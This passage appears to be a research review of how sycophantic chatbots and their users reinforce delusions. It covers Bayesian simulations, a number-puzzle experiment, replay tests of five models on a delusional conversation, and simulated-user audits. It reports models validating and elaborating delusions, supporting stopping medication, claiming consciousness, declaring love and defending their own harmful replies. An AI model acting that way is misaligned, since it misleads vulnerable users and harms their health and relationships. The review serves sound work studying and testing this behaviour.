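These numbers are calculated from the paper's settings. A fact that supports the falsehood would have a 3/5 chance of turning up if the falsehood were true and a 2/5 chance if it were not. An unwarned user who hears such a fact multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5, and one who hears an opposing fact divides them by 1.5. If she starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, her odds reach about 86 to 1 (a probability of 98.9%) after 11 more confirming replies than opposing ones, and about 130 to 1 (99.2%) after 12.

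The table compares four bots, including one that can pick which facts to mention but can't invent any.

| Bot | Replies that support the falsehood, user at 50% | User at 90% | User near 100% | Users who reach 99% within 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% | 40% | about 0.7% |
| Random claims in every round (control) | 50% | 50% | 50% | about 23% |
| Sycophantic in every round, free to invent | 50% | 90% | 100% | about 50% |
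| Sycophantic in every round, true facts only | 40% | 59% | 64% | about 15% |

The user's belief does not affect the replies of the impartial bot or the control. The feedback appears in the two sycophantic bots, whose replies get worse as she becomes more convinced. The control and the inventing sycophant support the falsehood equally often while she is undecided, so the gap between 23% and 50% arises entirely after she starts to favor one side.

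The truthful sycophant would be easy to miss in testing, because with an undecided user it supports the falsehood in 40% of its replies, as often as the impartial bot does. A tester would see a difference only by playing someone who already leans towards the falsehood.

### When the bot can only report true facts

Developers often try to make chatbots more accurate by having them look things up and cite their sources. Chandra and colleagues modelled this as a bot that must report one of the two facts truthfully but can choose which. This made spirals less common, but they still became more common as the sycophancy rate increased. Even at a rate of 0.1, they were significantly more common than with the impartial bot.

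The truthful sycophant can choose between two facts, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth. Both do so in 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of rounds, so in the other 64% the bot can find a true fact that supports the falsehood. An impartial bot would report such a fact only 40% of the time. When the user states the truth, the truthful sycophant supports the falsehood only if both facts do, which happens in 16% of rounds.

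If q is the user's confidence in the falsehood, an always-sycophantic truthful bot supports it with probability

0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

This exceeds one half once q passes about 71%. The average reply moves the user back towards the truth below that level and further away above it. Three net confirmations are enough to take an undecided user to 77%, past the tipping point, so a short run of unlucky facts early in the conversation can determine the outcome.

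The tipping point rises as the bot becomes less sycophantic, from 76% at a sycophancy rate of 0.8 to 92% at 0.5. Below a rate of about 0.42 there is no tipping point, because the average reply favours the truth however convinced the user is. But spirals were already more common at a rate of 0.1. Selecting facts to suit the user makes unlucky runs longer, so feedback can do harm even when the evidence favours the truth on average.

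### When the user knows about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who has been warned about sycophancy. She knows exactly how a sycophantic bot picks its replies, but not how often this bot is sycophantic. At first she treats every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply, she updates her estimate of the rate together with her belief about vaccines.

On average she learned to tell the bots apart. When the rate was high, she concluded that the replies were worth little and stayed near 50%, which kept her from believing the falsehood but also from learning the truth. When the rate was low, she trusted the replies more and moved towards the truth.

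Warned users spiralled far less often. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, notes that the paper's charts for them go up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for unwarned users. But at sycophancy rates between 0.1 and 0.5, warned users still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial bot. From 0.6 upwards the risk declined, because users can quickly spot a bot that nearly always agrees.

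The numbers are low partly because the simulated user knows so much. If she starts undecided and has a correct picture of how the bot works, Bayes' rule implies that she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible. A warning message in a real product doesn't give users such a complete picture.

Real people who suspect flattery don't always discount it, either. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. In user studies the paper cites, some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others regarded it as valid or even welcome.

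Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, rebuilt the simulation with 50 rounds instead of 100. Among unwarned users, 44.5% became deluded at a sycophancy rate of 0.8 and 50.6% at a rate of 1, close to the original results. Among warned users, the share stayed below 0.2% in every setting. Each setting had between 800 and 1,500 conversations, so at most two warned users became deluded in any one setting, too few to confirm or rule out the small effect that Chandra and colleagues found.

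Konigsberg then had each user talk to a friend for ten rounds. Friends of unwarned users ended up 11.4 percentage points less confident in the truth if the user had talked to an always-sycophantic bot rather than an impartial one. For friends of warned users, the gap was 9.8 points. Konigsberg concludes that warnings protect users but do little to protect the people they talk to.

The choice of baseline makes this result look worse than it is, because users in that group had mostly learned the truth from an impartial bot and could pass it on. Since the model is symmetric, an undecided person who had never used a chatbot would leave the friend the same 11.4 points behind. Most of the gap for warned users therefore comes from missing the chance to learn from an impartial bot, and a third group with no chatbot would have made this clear.

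### Why selective truth is hard to detect

Chandra and colleagues also combined the two remedies by giving a warned user a bot that could only report true facts. At sycophancy rates of 0.2 and above, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. The truthful bot misled warned users more often than bots that made claims up. The researchers suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect statistically when a bot selects true facts than when it makes claims up, but they didn't test this.

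The settings give this some support. A flattering bot that can invent freely agrees with an undecided user every time. A flattering bot that must be truthful agrees with her 74% of the time, because sometimes both available facts go against what she has said. An impartial bot agrees with her half the time. If she looks only at how often the bot agrees, she needs about 7 replies to be 100 to 1 sure that it is the inventing flatterer rather than an impartial bot. For the truthful flatterer she needs nearly 40 on average, and her beliefs can change a lot before then.

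She also has a good reason to keep listening to the truthful bot. If she knew a bot would invent support for anything she said, its support would not be evidence that she was right. But a truthful sycophant finds a supporting fact 84% of the time when she is right and 64% of the time when she is wrong, so its agreement should multiply her odds of being right by 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3. She is justified in counting each agreement as weak evidence, but an unlucky run of them can still convince her of something false.

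Disagreement from the same bot is much stronger evidence. The bot disagrees only when both facts contradict her, which is 2.25 times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right. Someone who uses an accurate but flattering chatbot should give a rare objection more weight than several agreements.

### The same idea tested on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a similar control with 557 real participants. They studied how a person's stated belief affects the evidence a chatbot selects, and how that evidence then affects the person's belief. Participants had to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even.

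In each of three rounds, the participant typed a guess, rated how likely it was to be right from 0 to 100, and got another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. If someone guesses "numbers that go up by two" and gets 8-10-12 in reply, the reply seems to confirm the guess, even though the guess is too narrow.

For one group, the chatbot had no special instructions about which sequences to choose. For another group, it took sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers. Every sequence on the list obeyed the rule, so all the evidence was true, but participants' guesses had no influence on which sequences they received.

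| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a random list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

When the return path was cut, participants found the rule five times as often. They also became much less confident, which was reasonable because most were still wrong. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm every guess.

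One limitation is that the researchers hadn't planned the comparison between the random list and the ordinary chatbot in advance. Another is that 16.1% of participants in the random-list group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The missing ratings can't explain the main result, because even if all the missing people had gained 5.4 points of confidence, like those with the ordinary chatbot, the random-list group's average would still have dropped by about 47 points.

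A more serious problem is that the random list probably contained more varied sequences than the ordinary chatbot offered, and variety alone could help people find the rule. Shuffling the chatbot's sequences, so that each participant got one chosen for someone else, would separate the two explanations. The variety would stay the same, and only the link to the participant's own guess would disappear.

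Contradicting every guess worked less well than ignoring the guesses, probably because a contradiction still depends on the guess. In the researchers' example, 2-8-14 refutes "numbers that go up by two" but fits "even numbers that go up", which is also wrong. A random sequence may refute both rules.

Batista and Griffiths also worked out what should happen to perfectly rational people who believe the evidence is independent when it actually comes from their own guesses. Let d₀ be what they have seen so far, and let each person pick a guess h* in proportion to how plausible it looks. The chatbot then offers new evidence d₁ of the kind that h* predicts. Averaged over everyone's guesses and the resulting evidence,

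E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

for every possible rule h. The reason is that the overall chance of seeing d₁, once everyone's guesses are taken into account, is exactly the quantity that Bayes' rule divides by, so the two cancel. The group as a whole gets no closer to the truth, while each person who keeps receiving evidence for the same guess becomes more certain of it. This holds for any number of possible rules, so the problem doesn't depend on having only two answers, as in Chandra's model.

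The task took most people about five minutes, and nothing important depended on it. A wrong idea about even numbers is also very different from a delusion. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is when people discuss something that matters to them.

### Forgetting, outside evidence and real sycophancy rates

The simulations by Chandra and colleagues show that a person can spiral without being irrational. Someone who moves only half as far in log-odds with each reply would need 23 net confirmations instead of 12, but an always-sycophantic chatbot could still provide them. Chandra and colleagues go too far in calling their results an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, because a stubborn person who ignores everything the chatbot writes will never spiral, however badly they reason.

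The simulated user also never forgets. If a tenth of her conviction, measured in log-odds, faded between replies, unbroken agreement would raise her confidence to at most about 98%. No conversation would then count as a catastrophic spiral, although she would be hardly any better off. If only a twentieth faded, she would still pass 99%.

A rival model includes a pull of this kind. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, object that earlier models explained the turning points with heuristic arguments and case studies. They describe the user's belief by its log-odds H, which is positive when she leans towards the falsehood, and write

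dH/dt = aH − Θ(H)

The feedback strength a is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much she enjoys flattery. Θ(H) is the pull back towards what she would believe without the chatbot. If she has no initial leaning, Θ(H) equals 2r sinh H, where r sets the strength of the pull. For small H this is roughly 2rH, so a slight leaning fades when a is below 2r and grows when a is above 2r.

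The two models make different predictions about how certain people become. With r = 0.5 and feedback at twice the threshold, the belief in Ghosh's model settles at about 90%. Holding it at 99% would take feedback nearly 11 times the threshold. In Chandra's model, confidence can keep rising as long as confirming replies keep coming. Repeated confidence ratings over a long conversation could help decide between the two models. Ghosh and colleagues didn't fit their equation to any data, so nobody knows what values of a and r describe real users.

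Chandra's user also has no source besides the bot. The same settings allow an estimate of how much outside evidence a fully convinced user would need to offset the bot's replies. Each reply from the always-sycophantic bot that invents facts moves her one step towards the falsehood, multiplying its odds by 1.5. A fact from an independent source moves her an average of 0.2 of a step towards the truth, because 40% of such facts point the wrong way. She would therefore need five outside facts per reply to stay where she was. If the bot could report only true facts, she would need 1.4, so outside evidence is much more useful when the replies are truthful.

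In Ghosh's model, outside evidence can seem to fail until it is strong enough to end the false belief. With feedback at twice the threshold, gradually stronger evidence lowers the user's confidence from 90% to about 79%. Beyond that point, feedback can no longer sustain the belief, which collapses. If the chatbot picks evidence to suit the user, however, its citations add to the feedback.

The model's relevance to current chatbots depends heavily on their actual sycophancy rate. Chandra and colleagues take 50 to 70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate, based on measurements by Fanous and colleagues (2025). Batista and Griffiths report that the chatbots in that study, which were tested on medical and mathematical questions, were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. For a bot that invents freely, a rate of 58.2% puts the tipping point at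 about 57% confidence in the falsehood. At 14.7% there is no tipping point, since one appears only above about 17%. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot picks the most pleasing claim over a long conversation, which is what π represents.

### Removing a path from real logs

With real logs, researchers can run a weaker version of the control by removing a path from a statistical model and checking whether its predictions get worse. Mehta and colleagues removed the path from the chatbot's messages to the user's, and found that the full model fitted significantly better than the reduced one. If the chatbot had only echoed delusions that would have developed in the same way without it, its messages should not have improved the predictions.

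The improvement is statistically very clear but small for any single message. Across the 180,921 messages that users sent, it raises the probability the model assigns to each message's actual label by about 0.8% on average. Like the team's other estimates, it is evidence of prediction rather than causation.

Chandra's simulation leaves out the strongest feedback path in those logs, the chatbot's influence on itself. The simulated bot has no memory and responds only to the user's latest opinion, so the loop breaks if the bot ignores that opinion. A real chatbot's own replies remain in its context, so feedback may still be the cause if the harm continues after the chatbot's errors stop depending on what the user says. An experimenter has to remove those replies as well before concluding that the model would make the same errors without feedback.

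## Testing the model's half and the user's half of a conversation

A conversation loop that runs through a user has two halves. In the model's half, the conversation so far changes the chatbot's next reply. In the user's half, that reply changes what the user believes, and so what they write next. Researchers can test the model's half alone by showing a model a finished conversation that its answers can't alter, and the user's half alone by deciding in advance how a chatbot will respond to a group of people.

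Most of the evidence concerns the model's half of the conversation, because researchers can run dangerous exchanges with a model as often as they like without hurting anyone.

### How to run a replay test

In a replay test, researchers put a fixed conversation history before a question and see how it changes the answer. Anyone with a suspicious log and access to the model's API (the interface programmers use) can run one.

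1. Fix the text of the history, including the chatbot's replies, and choose where to cut it. "No history", "half" and "all" is a reasonable start.
2. Write test messages that make sense at every cut. "I want to stop taking my medication" works in an empty session, but "did last night's experiment succeed?" doesn't.
3. Send each message in a separate session, so that one answer doesn't become part of the context for the next.
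4. Repeat every combination several times, because the same model can answer the same message differently.
5. Add a harmless history of the same length. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the content or the sheer amount of text made the difference.
6. Give the replies to raters who don't know which model wrote them, with written definitions of what to score.

The API presents inserted replies the same way it presents replies the model wrote, so the model continues from the inserted ones as if they were its own.

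In one experiment, *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), a study of how models answer personal questions in therapy sessions and interviews, compared 100 continuous sessions with 100 in which every question went to a new conversation. It summarises the result by dividing the average score with resets by the average score with the full history, which gives the share of the behaviour that remains without the history. The behaviour depends little on the history if this share is near 1, and almost entirely if it is near 0.

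### Five models and the same delusional history

Nicholls and colleagues ran a replay test using a 116-turn conversation (about 30,000 tokens) between GPT-5.0 Instant and Lee, a user played by a researcher. The researcher improvised Lee's messages, drawing on published cases and advice from psychiatrists. In December 2025, the team showed five other models none of this conversation, its first 50 turns, or all of it, followed by a new message from Lee.

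They wrote 16 such messages. In one, Lee asks for support in stopping his psychiatric medication. In others, he plans to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist or asks how to cut off his family. Every model received 12 of the messages at all three levels of history. The other four depended on the whole story, so the models received them only with the full history. The models gave 200 replies in total, one for each combination of model, message and level of history tested.

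Human coders rated the replies from 0 to 3 on a list of behaviours. The risk score is the average of four of them: accepting the delusion as true, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it, and making misleading claims about the AI, such as that it was conscious. The safety score is the average of another four: challenging the delusion, showing concern for Lee, directing him to outside help, and calming the conversation. The coders left out five replies to a message that revealed the test.

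| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Significant effects of more history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose, safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Risk fell, safety rose |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 to 2.12 and was already about halfway there after 50 turns, at 1.50. By the measure above, only about 36% of its risk remained without the history. When asked whether it was conscious, it denied having emotions or consciousness in an empty session, but with the full history it described itself as an emergent mind that the conversation had created.

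The full-history average may include the messages that the models received only at that level, which could exaggerate the rise. But even if GPT-4o had scored the maximum of 3 on all three of these messages that the coders rated, its average on the 12 shared messages would still have been 1.90.

GPT-5.2's safety score instead rose from 1.71 to 2.71, close to the maximum, within the first 50 turns, and its risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04. When Lee asked for experiments to prove that reality was a simulation, GPT-5.2 with no conversation history rejected the theory but still offered some tests of perception. After 50 turns of history, it refused the request and warned Lee that his interpretations were becoming fixed and self-reinforcing.

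Grok's results show why testers should look at a model's scores without history as well as how much history changes them. History made no significant difference to Grok's scores, but its risk score was already 1.65 without any. Grok also responded strongly to cues inside a single message. When Lee declared his love in an empty session, Grok replied that it had no feelings. When the researchers added a few details to the message, including the name Anima and some shared discoveries, Grok declared its love in return. This was an informal check, but it suggests that a few words implying a shared past can sometimes have the same effect as a long transcript.

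### Accepting a belief and adding to it

The coders scored validation (accepting a delusional premise as true) separately from elaboration (adding delusional content the user hadn't supplied). GPT-4o averaged 2.13 for validation but 1.44 for elaboration. Grok scored 2.49 and 2.08. With the full history, Gemini scored 2.67 on both.

The difference matters for a feedback loop because elaboration adds a new claim to the conversation, while validation only endorses the user's own. After the user has repeated the new claim a few times, it can look as though it was theirs. For example, Lee suggested that he and the chatbot might be the only real minds. Gemini's reply contradicted him by stating that other people were real, but added that the system wasn't rendering them at full consciousness because it was devoting its resources to the two of them. The reply introduced a mechanism that Lee hadn't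 thought of and that put him at the centre.

Nicholls and colleagues suggest that validation may be most dangerous for people who already lean towards a delusion, while elaboration could also draw in people with no such leaning. That is plausible, but their test involved no real users.

A reply can also give sensible advice for delusional reasons. After 50 turns, Gemini urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers because they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. A rater who looked only at the advice would pass this reply. But the reply reinforces Lee's belief in the simulation, and if he later decides that the tablets are hiding the glitches, he loses that reason to take them. Raters should score a reply's premises separately from its advice.

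Flattery was a poor indicator of harm. All five models praised the user little, and praise appeared in some safe replies but was absent from several of the most harmful ones. In the worst cases, the model continued from the delusion as if it were true, without stating that it agreed. An automatic filter that looks for compliments would miss these replies.

### When history makes a model safer

The opposite results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 mean that a short test can underestimate the danger of one model and miss the strengths of another. They also mean that "long conversations are dangerous" is too simple a rule for product design.

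Dropping old turns from the context to weaken a loop should help with GPT-4o, but with GPT-5.2 it would also remove the evidence that Lee was in trouble. In an empty session, GPT-5.2 treated his claim to have administrator access to reality as a metaphor and offered to help him turn it into a creative manifesto. A user in crisis who opens a new window might get that milder response. An operator can run a replay test on the specific model before deciding which turns to cut.

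Nicholls and colleagues think the safer models treated the history as evidence about Lee, while the others treated it as a world to continue. They suggest that training in broad values may explain the difference better than training on lists of forbidden replies. But the five models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

One of the 16 messages revealed that Lee was a fictional character and asked the model to assess its own performance. Gemini gave an accurate and severe account of how it had reinforced the delusions, while GPT-4o defended the conversation. Gemini could produce the right analysis from the same history but hadn't done so while the conversation stayed inside the story, so a model that passes a written test of clinical knowledge may still fail a replay test.

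### How far the replay results reach

The study found large differences between the two groups of models, but its statistical comparisons rest on 12 messages, and most combinations produced a single reply. The team generated five more replies for each of two combinations. Claude's five all took the same position. Grok's five answered a message that alluded to suicide, and four encouraged the idea while one hedged. A model's general stance therefore seems fairly stable, but a single reply could give the wrong impression of how often it fails.

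The human ratings were reasonably consistent. Three people rated 40 of the replies, and their agreement was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A single person rated 135 of the others. The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much conversation history the model had received, which could have influenced their ratings.

Length and content also changed together, because the second half of Lee's conversation adds grandiosity, dependence and a chatbot's claims to be conscious along with more text. Nicholls and colleagues doubt that an ordinary conversation of the same length would cause the same harm. They didn't include one, so the procedure above does.

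The tested models hadn't written the conversation history, so the test measures whether they can recover from mistakes they didn't make. A model that recovers well might never have made those mistakes. The situation can still be realistic, because a user may continue an old conversation after the provider has changed the model. The test can't measure how quickly each model would have led Lee into trouble by itself.

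The five models are also no longer current, and the API can behave differently from the consumer product. Nicholls and colleagues cite an audit by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that found such differences. The audit also found that one model's safety behaviour had reversed between tests two months apart. A replay test score therefore needs a date and the exact model version.

A larger comparison, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), followed 15 models through 30 days of messages from a user in the early stages of psychosis, using four evaluators and two automated metrics. It reports that the models' behaviour took four distinct courses, each harmful in a different way. It also criticises the Lee study for covering only five models, using an adaptive script, and leaving out delusions about the AI itself. The first criticism is fair. The Lee researchers did use an adaptive script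 to write the conversation history, but all five models then received identical text. The third criticism is hard to accept, since the chatbot in the Lee study takes a name and claims to be waking up. *DelusionEval* (2026) is another new benchmark for delusion-linked behaviour in chatbots.

### Context also changes answers about politics, ethics and trivia

Geng and colleagues studied more ordinary topics than delusions, which are an extreme case. They questioned models before and after persuasion or reading. GPT-5 changed its stated position on 72.7% of moral and safety questions after another model spent ten rounds trying to persuade it with information, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 27.2%. Reading changed models' answers less, although Grok 4 changed its answer to 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts by political writers and historical figures.

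A change of answer isn't always harmful. For the safety questions, the researchers chose requests that one model accepted and another refused, so a debate could make the permissive model more careful. They report that Claude often refused and that this tended to persuade its opponent. Some of GPT-5's large shift may therefore have been an improvement. Asking each question twice with nothing in between would also help, because models sometimes change their answers at random.

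In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated view after a debate in 24.9% of cases but its choice of action in 40.0%. If an agent can book, buy or send things, a tester who only asks for its opinion could miss much of the debate's effect.

Removing the most relevant sentences from a text didn't reliably reduce its effect on a model's answers. Geng and colleagues masked the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each survey question. Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading the complete conservative texts, and in 83 to 90% with those sentences masked. With three texts and ten questions, the difference is at most about two answers. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its individual statements. If so, deleting every sentence that mentions a user's false belief may leave much of the belief's influence in the context.

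Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whether a behaviour in one turn makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. They gave three open models 100 conversations from each of six sets of questions. For each set they counted how often a behaviour followed itself, and how often its absence followed its absence. Write p for the first proportion and q for the second. After a turn without the behaviour, the chance of seeing it next is 1 − q, so the carryover is

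p − (1 − q) = p + q − 1

If earlier turns make no difference, this is zero. The following figures are averages over the three models.

| Behaviour | Chance after a turn with it | Chance after a turn without it | Carryover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful request (Do-Not-Answer) | 89% | 30% | 59 points |
| Sycophancy when the user suggests a correct answer | 55% | 23% | 32 points |
| Sycophancy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 25% | 11% | 14 points |
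| Answering a factual question wrongly (TriviaQA) | 44% | 32% | 12 points |

In this model the effect shrinks by the same factor at every turn. A carryover of 59 points falls to about 35 after two turns and 21 after three, while a carryover of 12 points falls to about 1 after two. Simhi and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 largely followed the same pattern as the open models.

That refusals last longest would be good news if it meant that caution persists, but the researchers had sorted the questions so that similar ones followed each other. A model that refuses one question about making weapons will probably refuse the next, even if it has no memory of the first. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the carryover weakened. They take this as a sign that history matters mainly in coherent conversations, but shuffling would also weaken the carryover if similar questions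 simply get similar answers. Asking each of the sorted questions in a new session would separate the two explanations, because any carryover that remained couldn't come from the history.

Simhi and colleagues also examined the models' internal states at the point where an answer begins. The average states for refusing and complying were 34 to 67 degrees apart, compared with 6 to 14 degrees for right and wrong answers. Behaviours with larger angles between their average states tended to have more carryover. They describe this as a geometric trap, but the finding is a correlation, so the same two explanations remain possible.

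### Letting the simulated user respond

A replay test keeps the user's messages fixed, so it can't show a conversation getting worse by itself. Two other common designs differ in what can change as the conversation goes on.

| Design | User's messages | Chatbot's earlier replies | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Fixed | Fixed | The effect of a given history on one answer |
| Scripted user | Fixed | The model's own | How the model's replies develop when they can't influence the user |
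| Live simulated user | Respond to the chatbot | The model's own | A complete cycle, with an artificial user |

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used scripted scenarios written by clinicians. Each has 12 turns in four phases, which move from loneliness or curiosity to early delusional ideas, then fixed beliefs, then plans for action. The scripted user becomes more deluded whatever the chatbot writes, so the chatbot's score may worsen only because the later messages are harder to handle.

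In a live simulation, another language model plays the user. Spiral-Bench, a 2025 test that Nicholls and colleagues cite, examines sycophancy and delusions over many turns. The largest study with published detail is *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). It combined five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, to create 30 user profiles. Each profile talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to 10 turns. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

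Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. Conversations followed one of four patterns: they stayed safe, worsened gradually, became concerning after the first turn and stayed that way, or worsened and then recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest.

This rise doesn't by itself show that earlier turns made the chatbots worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users, with instructions to plan messages likely to draw out an unsafe reply. Its later messages may have been more provocative, which could exaggerate the trend. Each conversation ended as soon as the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, so the chatbots that reached turn 10 were mostly the safer ones, which could hide part of the trend.

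Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore ran two better-controlled experiments. They found the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7, then generated one new reply to the user's message just before it and another to a calmer version of that message. The new reply to the unchanged message is needed for comparison because a reply chosen for being unusually bad will often look better on a second try, even if nothing else changes. The calmer message led to much safer replies.

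In the other experiment, the researchers kept the user's message and replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next reply was safer too. Over the following five turns, the two versions of the conversation stayed about 0.4 points apart on the 10-point scale, and the gap didn't shrink measurably. This is some of the best evidence that one bad reply can make later ones worse. The result combines both ways this can happen, because the replacement reply stayed in the chatbot's context and the simulated user also responded to it.

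The effect was modest, however. Assuming both experiments used all 482 branched conversations, changing the user's message shifted the score of the chatbot's next reply by about 1.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much the differences vary between conversations), while changing the chatbot's reply shifted the score of its next one by about 0.4. The model that scored the later replies also had access to the conversation before them, so it may have scored the same words more favorably when they followed a calmer exchange.

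The automatic scores are about as reliable as one clinician's opinion. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, they correlated with the clinicians' scores at 0.49, while the clinicians' scores correlated with each other at only 0.41. The scores also depend on the choice of simulated user. When GPT-5 was both user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 1.02 to 1.9. The researchers note that 1.9 is still lower than any other chatbot's score, but those scores came from the original simulated user.

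### Whether simulated users behave like people

The main doubt about live simulation is whether the simulated user changes as a person would. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated users and measured how each side's behaviour in one turn predicted the other's in the next. In one set of conversations with real people, each side influenced the other, with coefficients of 0.074 from chatbot to user and 0.139 from user to chatbot. In one set of simulated conversations, the user-to-chatbot coefficient was −0.084, meaning that stronger behaviour from the user predicted weaker behaviour from the chatbot.

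The simulated users also kept seeking a close relationship at the same high level, however the chatbot responded. Their behaviour depended mainly on their own previous messages, with a coefficient of 0.581. Such users don't reproduce the half of the loop in which the chatbot influences the user. Testing with them may make a chatbot that would gradually draw a real person in look harmless, and may make one that gives way under constant pressure look worse than it would be in practice.

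Developers are trying to make simulated users more realistic. *AI Psychosis* (2026) based them on real people's Reddit histories so that the simulated users would write in a similar style and about similar concerns. *SimAI* (2026) gives each simulated patient a network of linked thoughts, emotions, bodily sensations and behaviours, and different parts of the network become active as the conversation continues. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed these patients and rated them as more authentic than those from the comparison systems.

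To test a simulated feedback loop, it is more relevant to compare how far real and simulated people's confidence moves in the same harmless conversation than to check whether the conversation sounds authentic. Clinicians in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues found the exchanges realistic and called only 1% of them clearly artificial, but a simulated patient can sound convincing and still become deluded three times as fast as a real one would.

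### What a chatbot's replies do to people

To test the user's half, an experimenter assigns people at random to chatbots that respond in different ways, and records their beliefs before and after. The final question should come from outside the chat, so that people don't simply repeat the last thing they read. Asking again weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

The number-puzzle experiment by Batista and Griffiths comes close to this. Confirming people's every guess rather than contradicting it made a difference of about 30 points to their confidence within about five minutes. Beliefs about one's family or purpose in life might be far harder to change, but a lonely person might also trust the chatbot more than these participants did.

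Research on AI systems other than chatbots points in the same direction. *Technological folie à deux* cites Glickman and Sharot (2025), who showed that people's judgements can change after they interact with a biased AI system. The paper also cites evidence that people's moods follow the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies, and that users tend to underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. A change in mood is different from a change in belief, though it could plausibly lead to one.

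According to the same article, research from OpenAI and MIT linked heavy chatbot use to more loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants, but loneliness can also cause heavy use.

Nicholls and colleagues recommend studying healthy volunteers and existing chat logs as a safer alternative to experiments on vulnerable people. The volunteer studies could test, for example, how a chatbot's memory or personality affects trust and small changes of belief. So far the experiments, which can establish causes, have involved mild beliefs over a few minutes. The logs contain serious delusions that last weeks, but they can't show what caused them.

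### How much of the mutual-amplification account has been tested

*Technological folie à deux* proposes an account called bidirectional belief amplification, in which the chatbot's tendencies and the user's reinforce each other. The chatbot tends to agree, adapt to the conversation and seem like a companion. The user tends to favour evidence for what they already believe, reason towards comforting conclusions and treat the chatbot as if it had a mind. On this account, isolation and some mental illnesses make the effect stronger.

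| Step in the account | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A chatbot adapts to a delusion in its context | Replay tests found this in some models and the opposite in others |
| Agreement makes a person more confident | A short experiment with a number puzzle |
| The stronger belief returns and changes the next reply | Live simulations, and associations in chat logs |
| An emotional bond makes beliefs easier to shift | Limited and mixed |
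| Mental illness or isolation makes a person more susceptible | Inferred from other psychological research |

The article's own simulation tests the return of the belief, but only between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One copy played a user whose colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch, with varying degrees of paranoia, and the other played the chatbot. A third copy rated how paranoid each message was. The chatbot and user influenced each other's paranoia, with coefficients of 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot.

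The simulation supports mutual influence between the user and the chatbot, but it doesn't establish that paranoia would grow without limit. If 0.374 and 0.450 are on the same scale, about 17% of a change in paranoia (0.374 × 0.450) remains after it passes from the user to the chatbot and back. Each side also carries over some of its own earlier paranoia. If both carry over the same share, s, from one exchange to the next, a change grows only when s + √(0.374 × 0.450) is more than 1, which requires s to be above about 0.59. The published summary doesn't give the carryover.

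The researchers had also told the chatbot what personality to adopt, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked open questions, to imitate what a chatbot might become after a long conversation. Testing whether a conversation can cause that change would require starting with an ordinary chatbot and seeing whether it became the reinforcing kind. The replay results for GPT-4o suggest that this can happen, while those for GPT-5.2 suggest that it isn't inevitable.

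The claim about vulnerable people has the least direct support. It draws on findings such as that people with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions from very little evidence. That could make them more responsive to a chatbot's agreement, but also to a good objection. The simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues can't settle this, because a language model played the users by following a written description of each illness.

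The role of the emotional bond is also uncertain. *Technological folie à deux* describes one study in which people's beliefs about general-knowledge questions shifted more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious was a weaker predictor. If the same is true of delusions, a chatbot that keeps reminding users it has no feelings could still be very persuasive, as long as they think it is knowledgeable.

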